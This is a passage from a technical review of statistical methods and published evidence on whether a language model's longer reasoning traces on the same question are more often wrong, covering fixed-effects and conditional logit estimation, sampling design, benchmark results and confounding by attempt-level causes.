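In a linear regression, the hybrid model and fixed effects give the same within slope. In a logistic regression, the hybrid and conditional estimates are usually close but not identical. According to Allison's post on Statistical Horizons, the hybrid estimate is still right in large samples if α_i is a linear function of the question's mean length plus an error unrelated to length. Conditional logit doesn't need this assumption.

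Traces could well violate the condition. If a model stops early on questions that are far too hard for it, mean trace length may rise with difficulty up to a point and then fall. α_i would then follow a curve that a single term for mean length cannot capture.

The bias is usually small. Allison cites one simulation in which the estimate was 45% too low, but it was an extreme case, with two observations per group and group effects that depended on the largest value of the predictor rather than its mean. The suggested check is to add the square and cube of the mean and see whether b_W changes. The hybrid model is still useful because it lets slopes vary by question, which standard conditional logit does not.

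### Unanimous questions

A question whose attempts are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the estimate of β. Given the number of right attempts, only one outcome is possible, so its conditional probability is 1 whatever β is. These questions also contribute nothing in ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each question, because their best-fitting intercepts are infinite.

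This can remove a lot of data. *Panel Data and Multilevel Models for Categorical Outcomes*, a set of teaching notes, shows output from a poverty study in which the software drops 324 of 1,151 groups. Beck mentions a study of military disputes between states in which 93% of the observations dropped out.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then n attempts are unanimous with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

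| Success rate | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 58% | 17% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 19% | 3% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 85% | 72% |

The estimate therefore describes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For a strong model on an easy benchmark, these may be a small minority. A developer who wants to cap trace length on every question would learn little about the questions the model nearly always gets right, although a cap could do harm there too. The set of questions also changes with the number of attempts. Many questions with a 90% success rate would drop out of the estimate at five attempts but enter it at 16, so two studies of the same model can get different slopes if length matters more on some questions than on others.

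A linear fixed-effects regression keeps unanimous questions and gives them a slope of zero. If Q_mixed and Q_unan are the sums of squared deviations in length on mixed and unanimous questions, then

b_all = b_mixed × Q_mixed / (Q_mixed + Q_unan)

Beck shows how much this matters in two published studies. Dropping the unanimous countries raised democracy's estimated effect on whether a country's leader had a graduate degree from 0.22 to 0.26. In Swiss naturalisation decisions, dropping the unanimous municipalities raised the estimated effect of coming from the former Yugoslavia on rejection from about 0.30 to 0.36.

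Beck advises dropping the unanimous groups from the linear regression when comparing it with a logistic one. But repeated attempts at a question are often unanimous by chance, and dropping those questions introduces bias. Suppose a question has a success rate of 90% and a true slope of +0.10, and each sample contains five attempts. In 59% of samples the attempts are unanimous and the estimated slope is zero. The linear estimate is correct on average over all samples, so the estimates in the other 41% must average 0.10 / 0.41, or about +0.24. Keeping only the mixed samples would therefore more than double the estimated slope. Conditional logit avoids this bias because it takes the number of correct attempts as given. It seems best to keep every question in the linear regression, run conditional logit alongside it, and report the share of questions that were unanimous.

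### Blurred question means

The between slope also suffers when there are few attempts, because chance variation in the question means pulls it towards the within slope. Grilli and Rampichini (2009), in *Measurement error in multilevel models with sample cluster means*, work out by how much. If S_B is the variance of the true question means and S_W the variance within questions, the reliability of a mean over n attempts is

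R = S_B / (S_B + S_W / n)

and a regression on the observed means estimates

R b_B + (1 − R) b_W

Suppose half the variance in length lies between questions and the slopes are those of the two-question example. With five attempts, R is 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 0.83, so the between slope of −0.20 comes out near −0.15:

0.83 × (−0.20) + 0.17 × (+0.10) = −0.15

It would be −0.10 with two attempts and about −0.18 with 16. In the Mundlak model, the coefficient on the mean is multiplied by R, which here shrinks it from −0.30 to −0.25. Adding more questions would make these estimates more precise but would not reduce their bias.

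Grilli and Rampichini correct the Mundlak coefficient by dividing it by an estimate of R. In the example, −0.25 / 0.83 recovers the −0.30, and then adding the within slope gives −0.20 again. The correction adds noise, so they suggest checking that the reduction in bias is worth it.

Lüdtke, Marsh and colleagues (2008), in *The Multilevel Latent Covariate Model*, build the correction into the regression by treating the group's true mean as an unobserved (latent) variable. They found that the observed mean can do better when a study samples nearly everyone in a group, such as almost a whole school class. A language model can always make another attempt at a question, so no study samples nearly all of its attempts, and the latent mean is the better choice for trace length.

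### One attempt per model and question

Many benchmark datasets have one attempt by each of many models at each question. They can show which questions draw long traces and which models write a lot. With an intercept for each question and each model, they can also show whether traces that are unusually long for their question and model tend to be wrong. But as with Wang's visual puzzles, one attempt per model can't show whether a trace was long because the question is hard for that particular model or because that attempt went badly.

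Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, use such data for a different purpose, which is to rank models more accurately. They adapt a method from educational testing that combines a student's answers with the time spent on them, and put trace length in place of time. Write m for the model and i for the question, with y_mi = 1 for a right answer and T_mi for the trace length in tokens. The equations are then

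P(y_mi = 1) = Φ(a_i θ_m + b_i)

log T_mi = ω_i − φ_i τ_m + ε_mi

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Model m has ability θ_m and speed τ_m, where a high speed means short traces. Question i has easiness b_i and typical log length ω_i, and the coefficients a_i and φ_i are how strongly ability and speed matter on it. Ability and speed each have variance 1 across models, and their correlation is ρ.

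Xu and colleagues fitted this to 138 combinations of model and prompt on four sets of mathematics problems, with one accuracy value and one length for each combination and problem. The estimated ρ was strongly negative on all four sets, so the more able models wrote longer traces. Using length also reduced the average error in predicting answers to problems that were not used to estimate each model's ability, to 0.183 from 0.269 for a standard model that ignored length.

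But ρ describes differences between models. Within a model, the equations assume conditional independence, meaning that length and correctness are unrelated once ability, speed and the question are given. Repeated attempts by one model at the same question share θ_m, τ_m and the question coefficients. They differ only in ε_mi and the luck of the answer, which are assumed to be independent, so the within-question slope for a single model is zero by assumption.

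Let a_i, φ_i and the variance of ε_mi all be 1, and let ρ be −0.8, the value that Xu and colleagues use in their simulations. The equations then imply that, across models on one question, the correlation between log length and the underlying tendency to be right is +0.4, even though it is zero for each model separately. An analyst who compared 100 models on one question would find that longer traces were more often right, and could easily mistake this for a benefit of writing more.

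Data from repeated attempts contradict the assumption that length and correctness are unrelated within a question. In *ShorterBetter*, wrong attempts were much longer than right ones at the same problems. Those attempts came from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Xu and colleagues' sample also includes such models. Research on people casts doubt on the equivalent assumption about response time and accuracy. Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues warn in *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy* (2017) that it may be unrealistic, and *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* (2018) cites several datasets in which it failed. *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* (2024) describes such dependence as common.

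Xu and colleagues concede that some models reason at length and still get hard questions wrong, but treat this mainly as a sign that ρ may differ between models. Their robustness checks vary the shape of the accuracy curve, the distribution of lengths, the size of ρ and the number of questions. All of the simulated data still satisfy conditional independence, so the checks don't show what happens when it fails.

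A simple way to relax the assumption would be to add a term c ε_mi to the first equation, which lets an unusually long trace change the chance of a right answer. The published version is equivalent to c = 0. With one attempt per model and question, however, c would again mix the difficulty of a question for a particular model with differences between attempts.

Length can still be used to rank models, but it changes what the ranking rewards. Before any answers are observed, a model with speed τ_m has an expected ability of ρτ_m. If ρ is −0.8, a model one standard deviation slower than average has an expected ability 0.8 standard deviations above average. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered 14 correctly and a "Thinking" version of the same model answered 15. The Instruct version had longer traces on average (5,922 tokens against 5,168) and ranked higher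 when length was included. A developer could presumably improve a model's score in such a ranking somewhat by training it to write more.

### Hierarchical Bayesian evaluation

A Bayesian multilevel model is another way to handle small numbers of attempts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. It treats evaluation data as nested, with repeated attempts inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains such as coding. Each level's estimates come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a group with little data moves towards the others, which is called partial pooling. The model gives a full probability distribution for each quantity, from which the analyst can read off an interval.

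In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 0.47 on 1,257 coding items and 0.84 on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over items would be about 0.78 because most of the items tested reasoning, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two rates.

Partial pooling partly solves the problem with unanimous questions. If all five attempts at a question are right, data from the other questions keep its estimated success rate below 100%, so its intercept stays finite and the question stays in the analysis. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. With so little data, the results will depend more on the prior (the distribution the analyst assumes before seeing any outcomes), so it makes sense to try more than one.

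Partial pooling alone does not separate the within and between slopes. An intercept drawn from a common distribution is a random intercept, and it produces the same blended slope if raw length is the only predictor. The regression also needs each question's mean length, ideally as a latent mean, and one row per attempt. The coding and reasoning example uses only the number of right answers in each domain, which is enough to estimate a success rate but not to tell which attempts were long.

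Luettgau and colleagues also ran several models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task at different levels of reasoning effort. Repeats at the same level would give natural variation in length, while comparing levels is an experiment.

### A sampling design

For a single model, a reasonable default is 200 questions with 16 attempts each, or 3,200 attempts. Estimating each question's mean uses one degree of freedom, so the precision of a within-question slope shared by all questions depends roughly on the number of questions times n − 1, where n is the number of attempts per question. With 3,200 attempts, this product is 640 × 4 = 2,560 at five per question, 200 × 15 = 3,000 at 16, and 100 × 31 = 3,100 at 32. Going beyond 16 therefore adds little precision and leaves fewer questions, which matters if the slope differs between them. With 16 attempts per question,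 the reliability of the question means is 0.94 when half the variance in length lies between questions.

Running more attempts per question helps little when a benchmark is too easy, since 32 attempts at a question with a 99% success rate will all succeed 72% of the time. It takes less compute to run a pilot of perhaps eight attempts per question and then choose more of the questions with mid-range success rates. The main analysis should use fresh attempts, because some questions will have had mixed results in the pilot by luck, and reusing those attempts would bias the estimate. The slope will describe the chosen questions rather than the whole benchmark, unless the analyst reweights them.

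All attempts at a question should use the same model version, prompt, temperature, tools and token limit, and each should start in a new session. If half the attempts ran at a higher temperature, and this made the traces longer and less accurate, the within-question slope would partly measure temperature. Running every question once before starting any second attempts also helps, because it keeps an unannounced model update from falling between one question's attempts and another's.

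The token limit can distort the comparison, because an attempt that reaches it before answering is long and most graders mark it wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time at every length, but a tenth of its attempts hit the limit, accuracy will appear to drop from 80% to zero among the longest traces. Excluding those attempts can also bias the comparison, because they are the longest and might have turned out differently from the rest. Xu and colleagues set a limit of 10,240 tokens and mildly penalized repetition, because some models would otherwise repeat themselves until they reached the limit.

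It is better to set the limit high enough that few attempts reach it, record why each attempt stopped, and, if more than a few reach the limit, rerun all attempts at the affected questions with a higher one. The researcher can then report the slope twice, once counting the remaining truncated attempts as wrong and once excluding them. If the sign changes, the researcher can't determine the direction of the association from the data.

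Researchers reporting a within-question comparison should give the number of questions and attempts, the shares of questions answered correctly on every attempt and on none, and the typical spread of length within a question. They should also specify whether length covers the reasoning trace alone or includes the final answer. For the within-question slope, the linear estimate with standard errors clustered by question is the easiest to interpret. It should be reported alongside the unweighted average of the individual question slopes, with conditional logit as a check. Any between-question slope should be reported with the reliability of the question means. Publishing one row per attempt, with the question, length, outcome and reason for stopping, would let other researchers recompute all of these figures.

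## Are longer traces on the same question more often wrong?

Usually they are, at least in mathematics and science. Several research teams have run one model many times on the same questions, and in most of their comparisons the longer attempts were less accurate. The pattern is weak on questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right, and in some of the data the shortest attempts are also often wrong.

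### Ten models with the question held constant

The broadest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who tested ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B. They used 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems, with 50 from each of six difficulty levels. They also used all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Each model generated 16 traces per question, or 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces in total.

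The analysis correlated trace length with correctness using question fixed effects, after dropping questions whose traces were all correct or all wrong. Dropping them makes the correlation stronger than it would be over the whole benchmark, but it can't change the sign.

The correlation between length and accuracy was negative for most models on both sets of questions. Feng and colleagues show the coefficients as colours on a heat map, with stars for significance, so their results are better evidence for the sign of the correlation than for its size. Claude 3.7 was an exception on GPQA-Diamond, where it showed no significant correlation overall, although one did appear among the questions labelled as hard for graduates. On the easier HARP questions, the results were mixed, and longer traces from some DeepSeek models were occasionally more accurate.

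The correlations were most consistently significant at HARP's three hardest levels. This may be partly because the easier levels had less usable data. Feng and colleagues left out level 1 because fewer than 100 traces remained, which means at most six of its 50 questions had mixed results. Levels 2 and 3 probably lost many questions too, and a correlation of the same size is less likely to reach significance with fewer traces.

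The paper presents a mixed model as further evidence because the model's coefficients agree with the significant correlations. But the model has only a random intercept for each question, so its slope still partly reflects differences between questions and adds little support.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, is a more serious concern. For nine of the ten models, the 16 traces pool four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, so some of the correlation may reflect temperature. Claude 3.7 ran only at 1.0, so it avoids this problem, and it is also the main exception on GPQA-Diamond. Subtracting a separate mean for each question and temperature would settle whether temperature contributes. But other researchers have found the same general pattern at a single temperature, so temperature is unlikely to explain all of the correlation.

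Two other properties of the traces correlated with accuracy. For most models, accuracy was higher when a smaller share of the text reviewed earlier steps, but the opposite held for Claude 3.7 on mathematics. The fraction of steps in branches that the model later abandoned correlated negatively with accuracy for all ten models on both sets, which made it a more consistent predictor than length. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues edited traces to test whether abandoned branches cause lower accuracy.

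As a practical test, Feng and colleagues drew 64 traces per problem and kept only the shortest. On AIME 2025, this improved accuracy for most models but not for GPT-oss 120B. On a fresh set of HARP questions, it helped Claude 3.7, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen's accuracy fell to zero. They suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training. Its shortest traces may also have often been blank or broken. In either case, always taking the shortest trace is not a safe rule.

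### The size of the gap

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, give actual sizes. They drew 20 attempts per question from four models, all at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the accuracy of the shortest attempt, a random one and the longest. The mathematics columns average three competitions of 30 problems each, and all figures are percentages:

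| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest attempt did worse than a random one for every model on every benchmark. The shortest did better than a random one in 12 of the 16 cases, though usually by a smaller margin. In mathematics, the longest attempt scored 12 to 19 points lower than a random one, and the shortest scored 2 to 16 points higher.

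This isn't just because the longest attempts are further from the average length. DeepSeek-R1's shortest mathematics attempts were about 6,200 tokens shorter than random ones and 5.1 points more accurate, or 0.8 points per 1,000 tokens. Its longest were about 5,700 tokens longer and 19.3 points less accurate, or 3.4 points per 1,000 tokens. For Nemotron, the two rates were almost equal, at 3.0 and 2.8. A single slope would describe Nemotron fairly well but would hide the difference between DeepSeek-R1's two rates.

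These averages include unanimous questions, on which all three choices score the same, so the gaps on the remaining questions must be larger. But the smaller gains are fragile. QwQ's 2.2-point gain in mathematics is only two problems out of 90. Truncation doesn't explain the lower accuracy of the longest attempts, because Hassid and colleagues excluded attempts still unfinished at the 32,768-token limit.

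Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled far more attempts per problem (128) and plotted accuracy against length for individual problems of varying difficulty. Accuracy fell as length increased, both for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had extensive training in long reasoning, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. The pattern is therefore not confined to models that write very long traces.

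### A curve rather than a line

Even when the slope is negative, the shortest attempt isn't always the most accurate. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten attempts per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, then ranked the attempts by length. For the model the paper calls R1-Distill, accuracy was highest for the second-shortest attempt on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. For DeepScaleR, it was highest for the shortest on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. In all four cases, accuracy declined among the longer attempts.

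Truncation may explain part of that decline. Su and colleagues capped attempts at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them probably hit the cap.

They also report that on roughly 5% of questions for DeepScaleR and 10% for R1-Distill, the second-longest attempt was right and the longest was wrong. They take this as a sign that excessive reasoning can undo a correct answer. But the attempts are separate, so the longest one did not undo the second-longest one's answer. If a model were right 90% of the time at every length, the same pattern would appear by chance on 9% of questions (0.9 × 0.1).

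*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a similar curve from 50 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. It sorts each problem's traces into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a maximum and then fell, and the average over all 30 problems had the same shape. The average uses lengths rescaled so that each problem's shortest trace is at 0 and its longest at 1, which makes the scale depend on only two of the problem's 50 traces. One very long trace would push most of the others into the lowest bins, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

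The same authors gave DeepSeek-R1 multiplication problems, with 40 pairs of numbers at each size and six attempts per pair. The model was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong above twelve, regardless of trace length. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy again rose and then fell as traces got longer. The trace-length bins here mix different pairs of numbers, but pairs with the same number of digits are probably about equally hard.

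Estimating individual curves like these requires many attempts. *To Think or Not to Think* checks how reliably a small sample shows whether the shorter or the longer half of a question's attempts is more accurate. When one half was more accurate across 16 attempts, random subsets of eight of those attempts gave the same result only about 74% of the time.

### The choice of yardstick

*To Think or Not to Think* has the most detailed data on how the curve varies with difficulty. It sampled 64 attempts per question by three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems. The curve peaked near the average length of the correct attempts only on questions the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time.

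To combine questions, the authors rescaled each attempt's length by subtracting the mean length of that question's correct attempts and dividing by the standard deviation of those lengths. They therefore had to drop questions with fewer than three correct attempts, about 5% of the MATH problems and 2% to 3% of GSM8K, so the curves leave out the hardest questions.

The scale also pulls correct attempts, but not wrong ones, toward zero, because only correct attempts are used to calculate the mean. If a question has only three correct attempts, none of them can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their mean, so every attempt beyond that point must be wrong. This would produce a peak near zero even if length and correctness were unrelated.

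The distortion fades as the number of correct attempts grows. A partly solvable question has at least 17 correct attempts out of 64. If right and wrong attempts had the same normal distribution of length, the wrong attempts would look only about a tenth more spread out on this scale. That could slightly exaggerate the fall on either side of the peak, but it probably doesn't create the whole curve. Standardising by the mean and spread of all 64 attempts would avoid the problem.

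The choice of scale also affects how the result compares with the negative correlations that Feng and colleagues report. If wrong attempts are longer on average, the mean length of correct attempts is below the mean of all attempts. A peak at or slightly below the correct attempts' mean is therefore also below the overall mean, and a straight line fitted to the curve will usually slope downward. The two findings are compatible because most attempts are past the peak and a few are too short.

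### Why the middle questions stand out

Length seems to matter most on partly solvable questions, but some of this comes from measuring accuracy in percentage points. If a longer trace halved the odds of being right on every question, accuracy would fall from 50% to 33% on a medium-difficulty question, but only from 95% to 90% on an easy one and from 10% to 5% on a hard one. The association would be equally strong on all three in log-odds, but a plot of accuracy against length would show a steep line for the medium-difficulty question and much flatter lines for the other two.

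In *To Think or Not to Think*, Qwen3-8B answered 1,148 of its 1,218 easy GSM8K questions correctly on all 64 attempts, so no relation between length and correctness could appear on those questions. Fitting a conditional logit separately to each group would show whether the association really is weaker on easy and hard questions.

Percentage points are still the right measure for finding where accuracy might change, and the differences can be large on the middle questions. *To Think or Not to Think* also compares accuracy between the shorter and longer halves of 32 attempts per problem. For a version of Qwen3-4B trained further on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers, the average gap on partly solvable problems was 56 points on AIME 2025 and 25 points on AIME 2026. These are absolute gaps, so they don't show which half did better, and chance alone would produce a gap of up to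 about 14 points with halves of 16. They also come from few problems, since each competition has only 30.

Feng and colleagues found stronger correlations on harder questions, which may be compatible with a peak in the middle because the two papers measured difficulty differently. Feng and colleagues used HARP's human difficulty labels, while *To Think or Not to Think* grouped questions by the model's own success rate. A problem that is very hard for a student may be one that a strong model solves half the time. Feng and colleagues also removed every question that a model never solved, so even their hardest level contained only problems that the model could sometimes solve.

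### Comparisons between problems

Averaging over whole questions makes the relationship between length and accuracy look simpler and more strongly negative. Su and colleagues report correlations of −0.68 and −0.72 on MATH and of −0.53 and −0.16 on GSM8K. DeepScaleR's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,106 tokens, against 2,460 for its right ones. On the same questions, however, the models did best with their shortest or second-shortest attempt on MATH and their second- or fourth-shortest on GSM8K. A trace can therefore also be too short, which the correlations alone don't show.

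Even between questions, length and accuracy aren't linearly related. In three of the four model-dataset combinations, traces were longest on average for questions the model solved occasionally, and shorter for those it never solved. Nonlinearity of this kind can bias a hybrid logistic model.

*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) measures the length of the problem and of a human-written solution, not the length of the trace. Cabrera and colleagues gave 607 new mathematics problems to five models, with five attempts each, and compared the failure rate with both word counts. The rank correlation was 0.28 for problem length and 0.32 for solution length. In their regressions, doubling the problem length was associated with a failure rate about 8 points higher, and doubling the solution length with one about 9.5 points higher.

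Both lengths are the same for every attempt at a problem, so these effects are entirely between problems. The regressions include random intercepts and slopes for the five models but not for the problems. They therefore treat the five models' results on one problem as independent after accounting for each model's general tendencies, which probably understates the uncertainty. Cabrera and colleagues suggest adding problem effects in future work, and they call the associations descriptive rather than causal.

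They also rejected or revised any problem that did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking fail. Short problems therefore had to be hard in some other way, which may have weakened the association with length. The results are a good reason to account for problem length when comparing benchmarks, but they aren't evidence about whether a model's longer attempts at the same problem are worse.

### Results from newer models

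*To Think or Not to Think* repeats its within-question analysis on two models from Google's more recent Gemma 4 family and on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The curves were broadly similar, although less clear for some models and difficulty groups. However, all three models are small.

Figures for larger recent models mostly compare different problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved when its authors collected them. Wrong runs were longer on average for all seven models with published figures:

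| Model | Correct runs (thousand tokens) | Wrong runs (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol Max | 18.4 | 39.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.2 | 62.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5 | 59.2 |

The models had one attempt at nearly every problem, so the table mainly compares the few problems they solved with about a hundred they did not. Kimi K2.6 solved only one problem, so its average for correct runs comes from a single run. Ten of the 113 problems had known solutions, and five of the seven models solved nothing outside those ten. The gap could come entirely from differences between those ten problems and the open ones.

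*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, makes the same kind of comparison outside mathematics. Models of different sizes and from different developers typically wrote more on questions they got wrong. Truncation may partly explain this in some models, since MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached the 32,000-token limit in 13% of its runs.

Even in pooled data, longer traces aren't always noticeably less accurate. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, divided attempts at MATH problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell sharply from the shorter groups to the longer ones for DeepSeek-R1 but hardly at all for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They had three attempts per problem, so the same data could also support an imprecise comparison within problems.

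The evidence that longer traces on the same question are more often wrong therefore comes mainly from open models from 2025 and from competition mathematics, with weaker support from science questions. For those models, the direction of the effect is well established. In mathematics, the longest of 20 attempts was 12 to 19 percentage points less accurate than a random one, while the advantage of the shortest varied much more between models. The differences in percentage points are largest on questions that the model solves some of the time, which are also the questions where an attempt can most clearly be too short.

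## Does length cause the error, or does a failing attempt run long?

A model that takes a wrong turn may write thousands of extra tokens trying to recover and still get the answer wrong. The wrong turn then explains both the long trace and the error, and a shorter trace wouldn't have helped. Su and colleagues describe their comparison of ten attempts per question as "holding all other factors to be constant", but causes like this one vary between attempts at the same question, so the comparison doesn't hold them constant.

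### Wrong turns, loops and settings

A wrong first step is the simplest of these attempt-level causes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They ended the first step at the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, and had the model answer from that step alone. On questions with both right and wrong attempts, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the answer from the first step alone was wrong.

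To test whether the step itself matters, Liao and colleagues planted errors. They took a correct conclusion the model had written, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the opening of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. This lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for R1-Distill and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

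The traces also got longer, but only from 946 to 1,120 tokens for R1-Distill and from 7,930 to 8,087 for Qwen3-8B. Blaming R1-Distill's 66-point loss on its 174 extra tokens would imply a loss of about 380 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, which is impossible. Planted errors of this kind are therefore a good explanation for wrong answers but a poor one for very long traces.

Errors that arise naturally may lengthen a trace more. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to label each paragraph of a small model's traces as valid or invalid. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the trace, and most of the extra text in wrong attempts came after the switch. The switches look early partly because their position is measured relative to the trace's final length. An error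 at token 2,000 is halfway through a 4,000-token trace but a fifth of the way through a 10,000-token one, so anything that makes failed attempts long also makes their errors look early.

Zhu and colleagues also restarted failed traces from the last valid paragraph. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. In those cases, the model could answer the question, and the failure depended on which continuation it sampled.

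Some failing attempts run long because the model keeps repeating a mistake. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trying to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made a mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, several times. There is no reason to think that stopping it after the first round would have produced a correct answer.

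Pipis and colleagues found that looping became less common as they raised the temperature, so temperature is another attempt-level cause if a dataset mixes several settings. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, for a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about two bits per weight, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the average length from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. Mixing prompts can create a similar problem, for example if only some of them ask for a careful answer.

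The distortion from token limits can also be large. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes counting tasks beyond the models' capacity. On these tasks, the median correct trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, the median trace with a wrong number about 2,700, and the median trace with no number about 6,400. Nearly all the traces with no number had hit the token limit.

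### Stopping when satisfied

Even an attempt with no mistakes or faulty settings can produce a misleading slope, because the model decides when to stop. Economists have worked out the consequences for people. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, model someone choosing between two options while evidence builds up:

Z_t = δt + αB_t

Here δ is the average rate at which evidence accumulates for the better option, and αB_t is random noise. If an experimenter stops the process at time t and the person picks whichever option is ahead, the chance of being right is Φ(δ√t / α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance rises with time. With δ and α both 1, it is 84% at t = 1 and 98% at t = 4.

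Now let the person stop as soon as the evidence for either option reaches a boundary b_t. The odds of being right, given that the person stopped at t, are

e^(2δb_t / α²)

A decision made while the boundary is at 1 is right 88% of the time. If the boundary later falls to 0.5, a decision made then is right 73% of the time. Slower decisions are therefore less accurate, even though the evidence is as informative as before and forcing everyone to wait would raise accuracy.

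Fudenberg and colleagues show that a falling boundary is the best policy for someone who loses a fixed amount for each unit of time and doesn't know how different the options are. If the evidence is still near zero after a long wait, the options are probably close, and it isn't worth waiting much longer. The rate δ is the same for every decision in this calculation, just as difficulty is the same for every attempt at one question, so the negative slope is a within-instance effect.

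A reasoning trace may work somewhat like a running total of evidence, though it isn't simply one. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupts models partway through a trace and asks for a trial answer. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. Further reasoning helped most when confidence was low and little on average once it was high. If models reason longer when their confidence stays low, the long attempts could be the least accurate and also gain the most from continuing. However, models often kept reasoning after they had become confident, so confidence is at most part of what determines when they stop.

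### Lessons from sibling studies

Epidemiologists compare siblings for much the same reason that researchers compare attempts at the same question. Siblings share parents and much of their upbringing, so a comparison within the family removes confounding from both. But *Sibling Comparison Designs* (Frisell et al., 2012) showed that the within-family estimate suffers more bias than the ordinary one from causes the siblings don't share.

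Suppose, for example, that trace length has no effect on accuracy. Half the attempts at every question begin with a wrong step, which adds 1,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, and nothing else makes attempts at the same question differ in length. The within-question slope is then −0.40 per 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that nine tenths of the variance in length lies between questions, as in the two-question example, and that this part is unrelated to accuracy. The pooled slope is then only −0.04. The true effect is zero, so both slopes are wrong, but fixed effects make the error ten times larger because they discard the variation in length that is unrelated to accuracy.

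More generally, consider a confounder that has the same effects on length and accuracy within and between questions and is unrelated to the other causes of length. Then

within bias / pooled bias = (share of the confounder's variance within questions) / (share of length's variance within questions)

Difficulty doesn't vary within a question, so fixed effects remove it entirely. A wrong first step may be more common on hard questions but still vary mostly between attempts at the same question. If 60% of its variance lay within questions, against 10% of the variance in length, its bias would be six times as large in the within-question slope as in the pooled slope. Similarly, Frisell and colleagues state that the within-pair estimate is always more biased when siblings are less alike in the confounder than in the exposure.

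Fixed effects may still be the better choice on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty, because the bias they remove could be much larger than the bias they magnify. But a strong within-question slope is not necessarily close to the causal effect.

Measurement error also does more damage within families, though it pulls the estimate towards zero. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated siblings with a real causal effect and no confounding. In a linear regression with sibling pairs, if ρ is the share of the measured variance that is real and r the correlation between the siblings' measured exposures, the within-family slope shrinks by the factor

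(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

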